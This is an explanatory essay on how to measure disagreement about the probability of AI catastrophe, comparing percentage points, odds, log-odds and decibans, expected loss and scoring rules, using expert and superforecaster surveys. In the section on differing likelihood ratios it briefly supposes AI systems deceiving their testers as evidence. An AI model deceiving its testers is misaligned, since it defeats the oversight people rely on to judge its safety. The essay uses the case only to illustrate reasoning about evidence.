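# Order-of-magnitude disagreement about AI risk and what would count as convergence

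## The disagreement over AI risk and the numbers used to state it

Many of the people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could one day kill everyone, or wreck civilization so badly that it never recovers. Others in the field think this is so unlikely that it hardly deserves attention. People on both sides often give a single number for the chance of such a catastrophe, nicknamed p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Published values range from practically 0% to practically 100%.

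Some disagreement is normal for any question about the far future, but the disagreement about AI risk is hard to attribute to ignorance. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that people with similar training, who work in the same organizations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI's risks. To judge whether their views could converge, we first need to know how far apart they are now, and that depends on how we calculate the difference.

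### What people have estimated

Individual researchers and executives supply the most quoted numbers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of doom at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10% to 25%, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, declines to give a number but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, treats LeCun's probability as effectively zero.

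These people aren't all estimating the same thing. Axios points out that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Sources also describe Amodei's 25% estimate differently. Axios gives it as the chance of a "catastrophic outcome", whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives it as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. A person could easily believe the first claim and reject the second.

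The estimates also differ in their time frames. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the columnist Tim Harford (2026) quotes the Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at at least 10%, which he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, but the article gives no time frame. In an interview that Harford cites, Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

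In surveys, at least, many people answer the same question. The largest, by the group AI Impacts, covers thousands of authors from a leading machine learning conference. According to Field, roughly 40% of its respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI above 10%. Field's own survey of 111 AI experts found two clusters of opinion, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Of these experts, 43% thought people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, while 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. Only about a tenth of the people Field wrote to replied, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

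The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran most of the research on this disagreement, also keeps a standing panel of AI experts. In May and June 2026, it asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. The median answer was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a median for 2100 of 2% if AI progress is slow, and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

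The estimates depend much more on which event the question describes. When the same survey asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert gave it a 62% chance, 31 times that panel's figure for the larger catastrophe by the same year. A low threshold probably also explains the alarming results of *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a 2026 study of 272 experts. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but the study counted any loss of over $100 billion as catastrophic.

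Practiced forecasters also disagree among themselves. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) collected six answers about AI for a list of potential precursors of existential risk. The answers ranged from 1% to 40%, with a combined estimate of 9.7%. Since September 2026, the Institute has also published the median forecast of four leading AI models. The first medians for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity were 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The Institute reports that the four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

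Two studies collected numbers from people who disagree about AI risk and also had them argue with each other. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 forecasters. By Hadshar's count, 80 were superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and 89 were experts. The tournament paid them for persuading one another as well as for accuracy, but few changed their minds. In a smaller follow-up, the adversarial collaboration of 2023, 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants spent eight weeks looking for evidence that would change each side's views.

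In the second study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked all 22 participants for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of population or economy. At the end of the study, the median skeptic said 0.12% and the median concerned participant said 20%. These figures are among the clearest statements of the disagreement because both groups answered the same question, with the same definition and deadline. The label "skeptic" is slightly misleading, since many in that group described themselves as concerned about AI, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

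### Points, ratios and odds

So how far apart are 0.12% and 20%?

A probability is a number from 0 (it certainly won't happen) to 1 (it certainly will), usually written as a percentage. The obvious way to compare the two probabilities is to subtract one from the other, which gives a difference of 19.88 percentage points.

We can also compare the two figures by dividing them. 20% is about 167 times 0.12%, a difference of a little over two orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so two are a factor of a hundred.

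A third way starts from odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

The odds for 20% are 0.2 / 0.8, or 1 to 4. For 0.12% they are 0.0012 / 0.9988, or about 1 to 832. The concerned group's odds are about 208 times the skeptics' odds. For rare events, odds and probabilities are nearly equal because the denominator is close to 1, so a probability of 0.12%, or about 1 in 833, has odds of about 1 to 832. As the probability rises, the odds grow faster than the probability, so the ratio between the two groups' odds, 208, is somewhat larger than the ratio between their probabilities, 167.

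Finally, there are log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. With logarithms to base ten, the log-odds of 20% are −0.60 and those of 0.12% are −2.92, which makes a gap of 2.32. Even odds, a probability of 50%, sit at zero, and each step of one multiplies the odds by ten. So a gap of 2.32 is simply 2.32 orders of magnitude in odds. (Many authors use natural logarithms instead, which turns the same gap into 5.34. Only the unit changes, as with miles and kilometers.)

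All of this would be a matter of taste if the measures ranked disagreements in the same order. They don't:

| The two estimates | Percentage points apart | Ratio of probabilities | Ratio of odds | Gap in log-odds (base ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% and 20% | 19.88 | 167 | 208 | 2.32 |
| 40% and 60% | 20 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.01% and 1% | 0.99 | 100 | 101 | 2.00 |
| 99% and 99.99% | 0.99 | 1.01 | 101 | 2.00 |

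Two people who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% and 1% are less than one percentage point apart, and both would be very surprised if it happened. But their odds differ by a factor of about 100, so in log-odds they are almost as far apart as the skeptics and the concerned. Two people at 40% and 60% are slightly further apart in percentage points than the skeptics and the concerned, yet their odds differ by a factor of only 2.25. Most people would probably call that a mild disagreement about a roughly even chance.

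The last row of the table is a real example. Yampolskiy's estimate appears as 99% in Field and as 99.99% in Axios, and few readers would notice any difference. But the first leaves humanity a 1 in 100 chance of survival, and the second a 1 in 10,000 chance. The ratio of the two probabilities is only 1.01 for doom but 100 for survival. The odds differ by a factor of 101 in both cases, which is a good reason to compare odds rather than probabilities.

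Log-odds have no finite value at exactly 0% or 100%, so someone who means exactly zero is infinitely far from anyone who gives a nonzero probability, even one in a billion. "Effectively zero" is also hard to place on this scale, because it could mean one in a million or one in a billion. Those differ by a factor of a thousand, but by only about 0.0001 percentage points.

The choice of scale even determines which of the two groups in the 2023 study was more divided. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the skeptics' final estimates ran from 0.0001% to 2%, and the concerned participants' from 2.4% to 55%. The concerned were more spread out in percentage points, with a range of more than fifty points compared with less than two for the skeptics. But the skeptics were more spread out in ratios, since their highest estimate was 20,000 times their lowest, compared with about 23 times for the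 concerned. On either scale, the skeptic at 2% was much closer to the concerned participant at 2.4% than to the median of the other skeptics.

### Who the superforecasters are

Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters, so how seriously one takes the 0.12% depends a good deal on how seriously one takes superforecasters.

The idea comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work. As Harford tells it, Tetlock noticed that expert pundits were mostly vague and that hardly anyone held them to account. The remedy was to have forecasters predict measurable events with deadlines, then score the results. Superforecasters are the people who score near the top in such contests. They are generalists, and few work on AI.

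Some people find that record decisive, because a superforecaster has made many predictions that could have turned out wrong and most turned out well, whereas an AI researcher's sense of what 5% means has usually never been tested. The experts may also be a skewed sample, since people who think AI may kill everyone are more likely to make a career of the subject and to volunteer for a study of it. A passage from the tournament's report, which a reader quotes under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, partly supports this. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

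Other people are unimpressed, with some reason, because the record covers short-term questions. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence on this kind of forecasting concerns geopolitical events up to two years ahead, and that in one large comparison of superforecasters with other participants, the average question stayed open for 214 days. No one yet knows how much of that accuracy holds for forecasts about 2100. Nor can anyone build up a record on human extinction in the usual way, because, as Harford notes, "set a deadline and wait" does not work well for that question.

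Superforecasters' recent record on AI itself is also poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

That counts against the skeptics, but they could be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right about whether it kills everyone. The median skeptic in the 2023 study already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, slightly more than the concerned group's 88%. Faster progress should still raise a risk estimate, because it leaves society less time to adapt, and the optimists and pessimists on the Institute's 2026 panel agreed on this. Their risk estimates were about five times higher under rapid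 progress than under slow progress. It is doubtful that the same factor applies to the skeptics' 0.12%, which is for a different event, but if it did, their estimate would rise to 0.6%, and the concerned group's 20% would still be more than thirty times higher.

Not all good forecasters agree with the superforecasters. Another reader of the Institute's announcement noted that Samotsvety and the forecasting platform Metaculus, which both did very well in a recent public contest, give higher estimates of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster does, though the reader admitted that this was a tiny sample. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the Institute's own forecasting benchmark, and the models' median estimate for a catastrophe by 2100 is 12.3%, more than double the human experts' 5%. Nobody has tested the models on questions about the year 2100 either.

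## How log-odds measure disagreement by the evidence behind it

The best argument for measuring disagreement in log-odds is that a given piece of evidence moves everyone the same distance on that scale, wherever they start. This follows from a few lines of algebra. In percentage points, the same evidence can move one person by fifty points and another by a tenth of a point, so subtracting 0.12% from 20% doesn't show how much a skeptic would have to learn to move from one to the other.

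### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Write H for a hypothesis, such as "AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100", and E for a piece of evidence. P(H) is the probability of H before the evidence, P(H | E) is its probability afterwards, and P(E | H) is how probable the evidence would be if H were true. Then:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

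The same rule holds for the hypothesis being false:

P(not H | E) = P(E | not H) × P(not H) / P(E)

The awkward term is P(E), the overall probability of seeing the evidence, which is often hard to estimate. If we divide the first equation by the second, it cancels:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

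Alan Turing gave an example in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime codebreaking paper (typeset edition 2015). Suppose one man in five dies of heart failure, and two-thirds of those men die in bed, compared with a quarter of men who die of something else. Turing admits that these figures are probably very inaccurate. If we learn that a certain man died in bed, the likelihood ratio is 2/3 divided by 1/4, or about 2.7. Multiplying by this ratio raises the odds of heart failure from 1:4 to 2:3, and the probability from 20% to 40%.

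Turing then adds two more facts about the man. His father died of heart failure, which is 2.4 times as common among men who die of it themselves, and his own bedroom was on the ground floor, which is ten times as common among them. If the three facts are independent, we can multiply all the ratios, and the odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%.

Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition:

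new log-odds = old log-odds + log of the likelihood ratio

The last term is the "weight of evidence". Independent pieces of evidence each add their own weight, and the total doesn't depend on the order they arrive in.

### Bans, decibans and decibels

The likelihood ratio is much older than Turing. According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015), Johann Lambert used it to measure the strength of evidence in 1760 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1777, and the philosopher C. S. Peirce wrote of "weight of evidence" in 1878. Turing, who doesn't seem to have known about Peirce, had a practical reason to take logarithms. Codebreaking could involve thousands of these ratios, and adding by hand is much easier than multiplying.

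Turing named his unit for weight of evidence the "ban" because the codebreakers entered these weights on tens of thousands of sheets printed in the town of Banbury. I. J. Good, his main statistical assistant in 1941, described this in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979). One ban multiplies the odds by ten. A deciban, a tenth of a ban, multiplies them by about 1.26, roughly the difference between even odds and 5 to 4. Good thought a deciban was about the smallest change in the evidence that a person can feel.

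The physicist E. T. Jaynes calls the same unit a decibel of evidence in *Testing binary hypotheses with binary data*, a section of his probability textbook. He tried rewriting the section with natural logarithms, which make the formulas neater, but went back to base ten because nobody has a feel for what the natural ones mean. Many people who write about AI risk count in bits instead. As Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains, evidence that is twice as likely if a claim is true as if it is false adds one bit, which is about 3 decibans.

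In *Weight of Evidence*, Good shows that there is little choice but to use a logarithm, starting from two requirements. The strength of a piece of evidence should depend only on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. A person's final probability should depend only on that strength and their initial probability. It follows that the strength must increase with the likelihood ratio and depend on nothing else. If we also want the strengths of successive pieces of evidence to add, the only possible measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, apart from the choice of unit.

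Good also argues against measuring evidence by the change in probability. Rises from 50% to 75%, from 75% to 100%, and from 90% to 115% are all 25 points, but the last is impossible. The first takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 3, while no finite amount of evidence would produce the second.

### The distance from 0.12% to 20%

The median skeptic's odds of catastrophe are 1 to 832, or 29.2 decibans below even odds. The median concerned participant's are 1 to 4, or 6.0 decibans below, so the two are about 23 decibans (7.7 bits) apart. Evidence 208 times more likely if a catastrophe will happen than if it won't would move the skeptic from 0.12% to 20%, and equally strong evidence against catastrophe would move the concerned participant from 20% to 0.12%.

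That shift takes nearly eight independent clues, each twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. Moving someone from 40% to 60%, almost the same distance in percentage points, takes barely more than one such clue.

Turing's three facts about the dead man add up to 18 decibans, so 23 isn't an absurd amount of evidence to hope for. However, facts about the fate of humanity don't come with statistics the way Turing's did.

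The 23-deciban figure is the amount of evidence someone would need to move from one group's estimate to the other's. The concerned participants may not hold that much evidence that the skeptics have never seen, since the two groups spent eight weeks exchanging arguments. Much of the gap could come from different starting views or different readings of the same facts, and the log-odds figure doesn't distinguish between these causes.

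On this scale, 0% and 100% are infinitely far from every other probability, so no finite amount of evidence can justify certainty. The AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*. Going from 99.99% to 99.999% takes about 10 decibans of evidence, and so does adding each further nine. Yudkowsky concludes that 0 and 1 shouldn't count as probabilities, much as infinity isn't an ordinary number.

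Most mathematicians would not accept Yudkowsky's claim that 0 and 1 are not probabilities. Standard probability theory gives "it will rain or it won't" a probability of exactly 1, and Yudkowsky concedes that some theorems would need new proofs. For claims about the world, though, avoiding 0 and 1 seems right. Someone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at exactly zero has odds of zero, and zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero, so nothing they observe can change their mind. Evidence could still change Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99%, but lowering it to 50% would take 40 decibans, which means evidence 10,000 times more likely if humanity survives than if it doesn't.

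### When both sides read the news the same way

Now suppose that something happens and both sides agree on how strongly it bears on the question. Each adds the same weight of evidence to their log-odds, and the difference between them stays exactly where it was. The percentage-point gap can do almost anything:

| Likelihood ratio both sides accept | Median skeptic | Median concerned participant | Gap in percentage points | Gap in decibans |
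|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.0012% | 0.25% | 0.25 | 23 |
| 1 (no news) | 0.12% | 20% | 19.88 | 23 |
| 100 | 10.7% | 96.2% | 85 | 23 |
| 10,000 | 92.3% | 99.96% | 7.6 | 23 |

If the news is reassuring, with a likelihood ratio of 1/100, the two camps' odds still differ by a factor of 208, but the gap between their probabilities shrinks from 20 points to a quarter of a point. A journalist might report this as convergence, even though the camps agreed about this evidence all along and their original disagreement is unchanged. If the news is equally strong but alarming, the gap grows to 85 points, which would look like polarization, though the original disagreement is again unchanged. So when a survey finds that the gap in points has narrowed, the first thing to check is whether everyone simply moved in the same direction.

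The last row of the table is a problem for log-odds, however. At 92.3% and 99.96%, both people expect a catastrophe, so it seems strange to say they disagree as much as ever. The top row has the same problem, since the two people there might well make the same decisions. Log-odds are good at tracking whether people have resolved what originally divided them, but we might also want to know whether they expect the same outcome or would make the same decisions.

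The gap in log-odds changes only when the two sides give the same evidence different likelihood ratios. Suppose a skeptic thinks AI systems would deceive their testers only in a world headed for disaster, while a concerned person expects such deception in any world with advanced AI. If the deception happens, the skeptic should raise their estimate of the risk a lot and the concerned person hardly at all, so the gap narrows.

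Disagreement can also widen without anyone reasoning badly. In a passage that Stults reproduces in *converging and diverging views* (2009), Jaynes shows that two people who receive the same data do not always move toward agreement. One reason is that we usually learn only that somebody claims something happened, and people differ in how far they trust the source. Jaynes thinks scientists agree quickly because they trust each other's experiments, while in politics hardly anyone trusts anyone.

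The same problem arises with AI. When a company warns that its own product could be catastrophic, one reader takes this as testimony from insiders and another as marketing. If a concerned reader gives the warning a likelihood ratio of 10 and a skeptic gives it a ratio of 1, the concerned reader goes from 20% to 71%, the skeptic stays at 0.12%, and the gap grows from 23 decibans to 33. A commenter on Stults's post objects that hearing a claim from a distrusted source should never lower our confidence in the claim, since even a liar is a little more likely to say something when it is true. That may well be right, but the two sides can diverge because their ratios differ, even if neither ratio is below 1.

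### Why the weights are hard to add up

This method works best when people know the probabilities involved. Jaynes imagines a factory with eleven machines. Ten of them make one defective widget in six, and the eleventh makes one in three. We take a box without knowing which machine filled it, so the evidence that it came from the bad machine starts at −10 decibels. Each defective widget then adds about 3 decibels and each good one subtracts about 1, and anyone who accepts the defect rates has to accept these amounts. After five defective widgets and seven good ones, the total is −2, or a probability of about 40%.

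For AI risk, nobody knows the equivalent of the defect rates, such as how likely today's models would be to sometimes deceive their testers if a catastrophe is coming by 2100, and how likely if it isn't. People can estimate these probabilities, but they have nothing like factory records to check them against. Good hoped that juries and doctors would learn to judge likelihood ratios directly, which he thought easier than judging the two probabilities separately. He may be right, but two people can still judge the same ratio very differently.

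The evidence is rarely independent. We can multiply the ratios for Turing's facts about the dead man only if, among men with the same cause of death, sleeping on the ground floor has nothing to do with dying in bed. A man too ill to climb the stairs might well do both, and then we would count part of the same clue twice. Jaynes warns that independence depends on whether knowing one fact should change how much we expect the other, not on whether one causes the other. Ten experiments in which AI models misbehave, each with a ratio of 2, add up to 30 decibans if they are independent, but only 3 if the first made the other nine entirely predictable. Addition still works in principle if we judge each new item in light of all the earlier ones, but this is much harder than adding up a column of figures.

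"No catastrophe" covers many different futures, which complicates the use of log-odds. In *Nonextensibility beyond the binary case*, Jaynes shows that with more than two hypotheses, the weights of evidence from separate items no longer simply add up. Two people can also agree on how likely an event is in each future and still draw different amounts of evidence from it. Suppose both think AI is 90% likely to automate most research by some date if it is going to be either catastrophic or powerful but safe, and 5% likely to do so if progress stalls. One thinks stalls make up half of the futures without a catastrophe, and the other thinks they make up only a tenth. If the automation happens by that date, the first person's likelihood ratio for catastrophe is about 1.9 and the second's is about 1.1.

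Nobody has listed every possible future, and an example from Turing shows why that is a problem when calculating odds. He describes three coded messages that all have the same two letters in the 17th and 18th places. He guesses, partly from other guesses, that the chance of a rule requiring this is about 1 in 5,000,000. The three messages raise the odds to 60 to 1 in favor of the rule. He then calls the whole argument somewhat fallacious, because it assumes that either the rule holds or the letters are random, when there are endless other explanations. Codebreakers could at least count on more messages arriving, and the three in Turing's example already supply about 85 decibans of evidence, enough to outweigh almost any bad guess about the starting probability. The evidence about AI catastrophe is far weaker, so the starting guesses still matter a great deal.

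Finally, the log-odds scale can turn small differences in probability into large disagreements. The lowest and highest skeptics in the 2023 study, at 0.0001% and 2%, were 43 decibans apart, nearly twice the distance between the two groups' medians. Some of that gap is probably noise in how people write down "very unlikely" rather than a difference in evidence. Good may be right that people can perceive a difference of one deciban near even odds, but surely not between 0.12% and 0.15%, which are also one deciban apart.

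### A forecaster who changed the weights

*His P(Doom) Doubles at the End*, podcast host Liron Shapira's interview with the math major Liam Robins, shows how much can depend on such judgments. In 2025 Robins assigned probabilities to 11 claims that would each undermine the case for doom, and combined them into an "inside view" of 37.5%. He thought this was far too high, so he reduced it with three "Bayes factors", the modern name for Turing's ratios. He used 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had all failed, 0.2 because superforecasters thought the risk was low, and 0.6 because AI developers and government officials seemed unworried. The product of these factors is 0.09, and applying it lowered his estimate to 3.38%.

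Robins mistakenly multiplied the probability by the Bayes factor, which should multiply the odds. Multiplying odds of 0.6 by 0.09 gives 0.054, which is a probability of 5.1%. His method also caps the result at 9%, even for someone whose inside view is 100%.

The factors probably weren't independent, either. Superforecasters know that past prophecies of the end of the world failed, and their estimates may already be low partly for that reason.

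A year later Robins decided that his whole approach had been wrong. He dropped the factor for failed prophecies because most came from cranks and religious groups rather than leading scientists, and because nobody would survive to record a correct prophecy of extinction. He also dropped the factor for insiders, calling it politically naive and noting that many insiders had since started warning about the risk. He kept the superforecasters' estimate of 0.88% but averaged it with his own inside view, now 42.22%. Weighting theirs at 60% and his at 40% gave 17.42%.

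In log-odds, Robins's overall estimate had risen by 7.8 decibans, a third of the distance between the skeptics and the concerned, while his inside view had risen by only 0.9. He says most of the increase came from changing the model. He also admits that the 60% was largely arbitrary and that he could have adjusted the estimate logarithmically instead. If he had put the same weights on log-odds, he would have got 4.9%, almost exactly what his original Bayes factors would have given the year before if he had applied them to the odds.

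## How probabilities measure disagreement by its consequences for decisions

Log-odds measure how much evidence separates two people. For decisions, there is a strong case for subtracting one plain probability from the other instead, because expected loss (the size of a loss multiplied by its probability) is proportional to the probability.

Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The expected loss is 1.6 billion lives at 20%, the median estimate among concerned participants in the 2023 study, and 9.6 million at 0.12%, the median among skeptics. The difference, about 1.59 billion, is the gap of 19.88 percentage points multiplied by 8 billion. The lowest estimate from a skeptic was 0.0001%. In log-odds, that skeptic was further from the median skeptic than the median skeptic was from the median concerned participant (31 decibans against 23). But the two skeptics' expected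 losses differ by less than 10 million lives, so on this measure they are close together and the concerned participant is far from both.

Likewise, cutting a risk by one percentage point saves 80 million expected lives, whether the risk falls from 20% to 19% or from 1% to zero. In log-odds, the first cut is about 0.3 decibans and the second is infinite, so log-odds don't help much in deciding which cut to fund.

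### When two people would choose differently

To get from an expected loss to a decision, we also need to know what prevention costs. Imagine a safety measure that removes a tenth of the risk, and write its cost as a share of everything a catastrophe would destroy. The measure is worth taking if:

probability × 1/10 > cost

The measure is worthwhile only if the probability is more than ten times the cost. If the measure costs 0.001% of what is at stake, the threshold is 0.01%, and both the median skeptic and the median concerned participant should support it. The skeptic expects a benefit 12 times the cost and the concerned participant expects one 2,000 times the cost, so they disagree only about how far the benefit exceeds the cost. If the measure costs 0.1%, the threshold rises to 1%, and only the concerned participant should support it. The concerned participant still expects a benefit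 20 times the cost, but the skeptic expects one of only about an eighth of the cost.

These small percentages correspond to large sums. If we count only 50 years of world output as lost, at a little over $100 trillion a year, the cheap measure costs about $50 billion and the expensive one about $5 trillion. To remove a tenth of the risk, the median skeptic should be willing to pay up to $600 billion, and the median concerned participant up to a year of world output. Someone who also counts future generations would put the stakes much higher. If the stakes exceed about 420 years of output, even the median skeptic should accept the $5 trillion measure.

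The individual estimates in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues show a similar pattern. Nine of the eleven skeptics and all the concerned participants finished above 0.01%, so on this arithmetic 20 of the 22 should support the cheap measure. Only two skeptics finished above 1%, and a third finished at exactly 1%.

*Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) calculates the loss from acting on a wrong estimate in any choice between two actions. If the wrong and correct estimates are on the same side of the threshold where the better action changes, both lead to the same action and the error does no harm. If they are on opposite sides, the loss is proportional to the distance between the correct estimate and the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, correcting someone from 49% to 90% has a large benefit, while correcting them from 51% to 90% has none.

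If 20% is correct, a skeptic who refuses the measure with the 1% threshold loses a tenth of the 19-point difference between the two, or 1.9% of everything at stake. If 0.12% is correct, a concerned participant who adopts it loses a tenth of the 0.88-point difference from the threshold, or 0.088%. The first mistake is about 22 times as bad as the second, so someone who can't tell which estimate is right should adopt the measure if they give the concerned participant more than a 4.4% chance of being right.

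The losses from the two mistakes add up to a tenth of 19.88 points, and the total would be the same for any other threshold between the two estimates. The gap in percentage points therefore equals the combined loss from the two mistakes per unit of loss that the measure could prevent, which is probably the best argument for measuring disagreement this way.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Subtraction works less well for someone dividing a fixed amount of money between causes. Suppose a foundation has $100 million to spend on AI risk and one other threat, which everyone agrees has a 1% chance of causing an equally bad catastrophe. Suppose also that spending has diminishing returns, with each doubling of the money for a threat removing the same fraction of its original risk. The foundation does best when the last dollar spent on each threat prevents the same amount of risk, which here means splitting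 the money in proportion to the two risks.

A person who puts AI risk at 0.12% would then give it $10.7 million, and a person who puts it at 20% would give it $95.2 million. Two people at 40% and 60% would give amounts less than $1 million apart despite the 20-point difference in their estimates, while two people at 0.01% and 1%, less than one point apart, would give $1 million and $50 million.

Only the ratio between the two risks affects how to divide the money, so someone who thinks both are twice as likely would divide it the same way. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for every source of extinction, so some of their disagreement about AI would not affect such a budget. But Rosenberg and colleagues note that the difference was much more pronounced for AI than for the other risks, so experts and superforecasters would still divide the money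 differently.

### Whether a 1% risk is already too high

Some of the skeptics didn't think their low numbers were a reason to do little. One called the overall risk "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". Another saw no reason for policy to depend on whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, since both were "too damn high". These figures concern a less extreme event than existential catastrophe, for which the groups' medians were 1% and 32%. The skeptics were much more likely than the concerned participants to name precaution as one of the best arguments for worrying about AI.

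A forecaster who had worked on the 2022 tournament argued, in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction justifies spending a small share of world output on prevention, and that AI safety spending so far is tiny by comparison. The forecaster also thought it a big mistake to dismiss this as "Pascal's mugging", a label for arguments that use enormous stakes to make a minuscule probability seem decisive, at least if the 1 in 1,000 is fairly robust. The argument seems right on methodical cost-benefit reasoning at 1 in 1,000, but it is harder to make to the two skeptics who finished at one in a million.

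However, 1% and 25% call for the same policy only when the probability at which a measure becomes worthwhile lies outside that range. A measure that removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile at both probabilities if its downsides are less than 0.1% of what is at stake, and at neither if they are more than 2.5%. The downsides of testing AI models before release and funding safety research are probably below 0.1%. Those of a long pause in AI development may well not be, because a pause would also delay any benefits of AI for medicine and living standards, and the loss would grow every year. Whether to support such a pause therefore depends on the probability.

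Participants in the study estimated the risk under a shorter pause, in which enforced international agreements had stopped AI capabilities research for at least six months by 2030. The concerned group's median was 9% with such a pause and 21.75% without it, and the skeptics' medians were 0.09% and 0.10%. If the pause itself caused these differences, the concerned should be willing to give up as much as 12.75% of everything at stake to get it, and the skeptics only 0.01%. These limits differ by a factor of 1,275, far more than the risk estimates do, because the groups also disagree about how much of the risk a pause would remove (59% for the concerned and 10% for the skeptics).

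But we can't really treat these figures as the effect of a pause. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants imagined the kind of world in which the event would happen, and a world that can agree on a pause is presumably more careful in other ways too. Participants also had only about ten minutes for the question, and the researchers inferred the figures for a world without a pause instead of asking for them.

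### Scoring rules

Each example so far has had one threshold, and a single threshold can hide large differences between forecasts. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) combines forecasts of 30% and 80% using various formulas and gets answers from 55% to 86%, yet four of the formulas lead to the same decision when the threshold is 50%. People who disagree about AI risk will face many decisions with different thresholds, and nobody can list most of those decisions in advance.

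Scoring rules offer a way around this. They are formulas for grading a forecast once the outcome is known, and the two most common are:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't

log score = −log(probability given to what actually happened)

Both are penalties, so lower is better. With logarithms to base ten, the two medians would score as follows:

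| Forecast | Brier, catastrophe | Brier, no catastrophe | Log, catastrophe | Log, no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 2.92 | 0.0005 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.097 |

The Brier score cannot exceed 1, so if a catastrophe happened, a forecast of 0.0001% would score barely worse than one of 0.12%. The log score has no upper limit. It would give the lower forecast a penalty of 6, about twice the penalty for 0.12%, and a forecast of zero an infinite penalty.

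Both rules reward honesty, because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Suppose the correct probability is p but someone reports q. Their expected Brier score is then worse than the best possible one by (p − q)², the squared gap in probability. Their expected log score is worse by

D(p‖q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which *Scoring Alternative Forecast Distributions* (2018) notes is widely used in information theory. Its size depends on which forecast is correct. If 20% is correct, reporting 0.12% worsens the score by 0.37 on average, but if 0.12% is correct, reporting 20% worsens it by only 0.09. With the Brier score, the average loss is 0.04 either way.

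Frankel and Kamenica show that the plain percentage-point gap between two beliefs can't be the value of moving from one to the other in any decision problem. Suppose you start at 50% and then learn the truth, which moves you 50 points. If you learn it in two steps, going first to 25% or 75% and then to certainty, you move 25 points and then an average of 37.5, for a total of 62.5. You end up knowing the same thing either way, but measured by the plain gap, the two-step route looks more valuable. The squared gaps add up to 0.25 on average by either route.

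### Combining the two scales

To get one number for a disagreement without deciding who is right, we can add the two Kullback–Leibler divergences together:

D(p‖q) + D(q‖p)

= (p − q) × log(p/q) − (p − q) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

= (p − q) × [log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q))]

= (p − q) × (logit p − logit q)

The sum, called the symmetric divergence, is therefore the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log-odds (also called logits). For the skeptics and the concerned, it is 0.1988 × 2.32, or 0.46.

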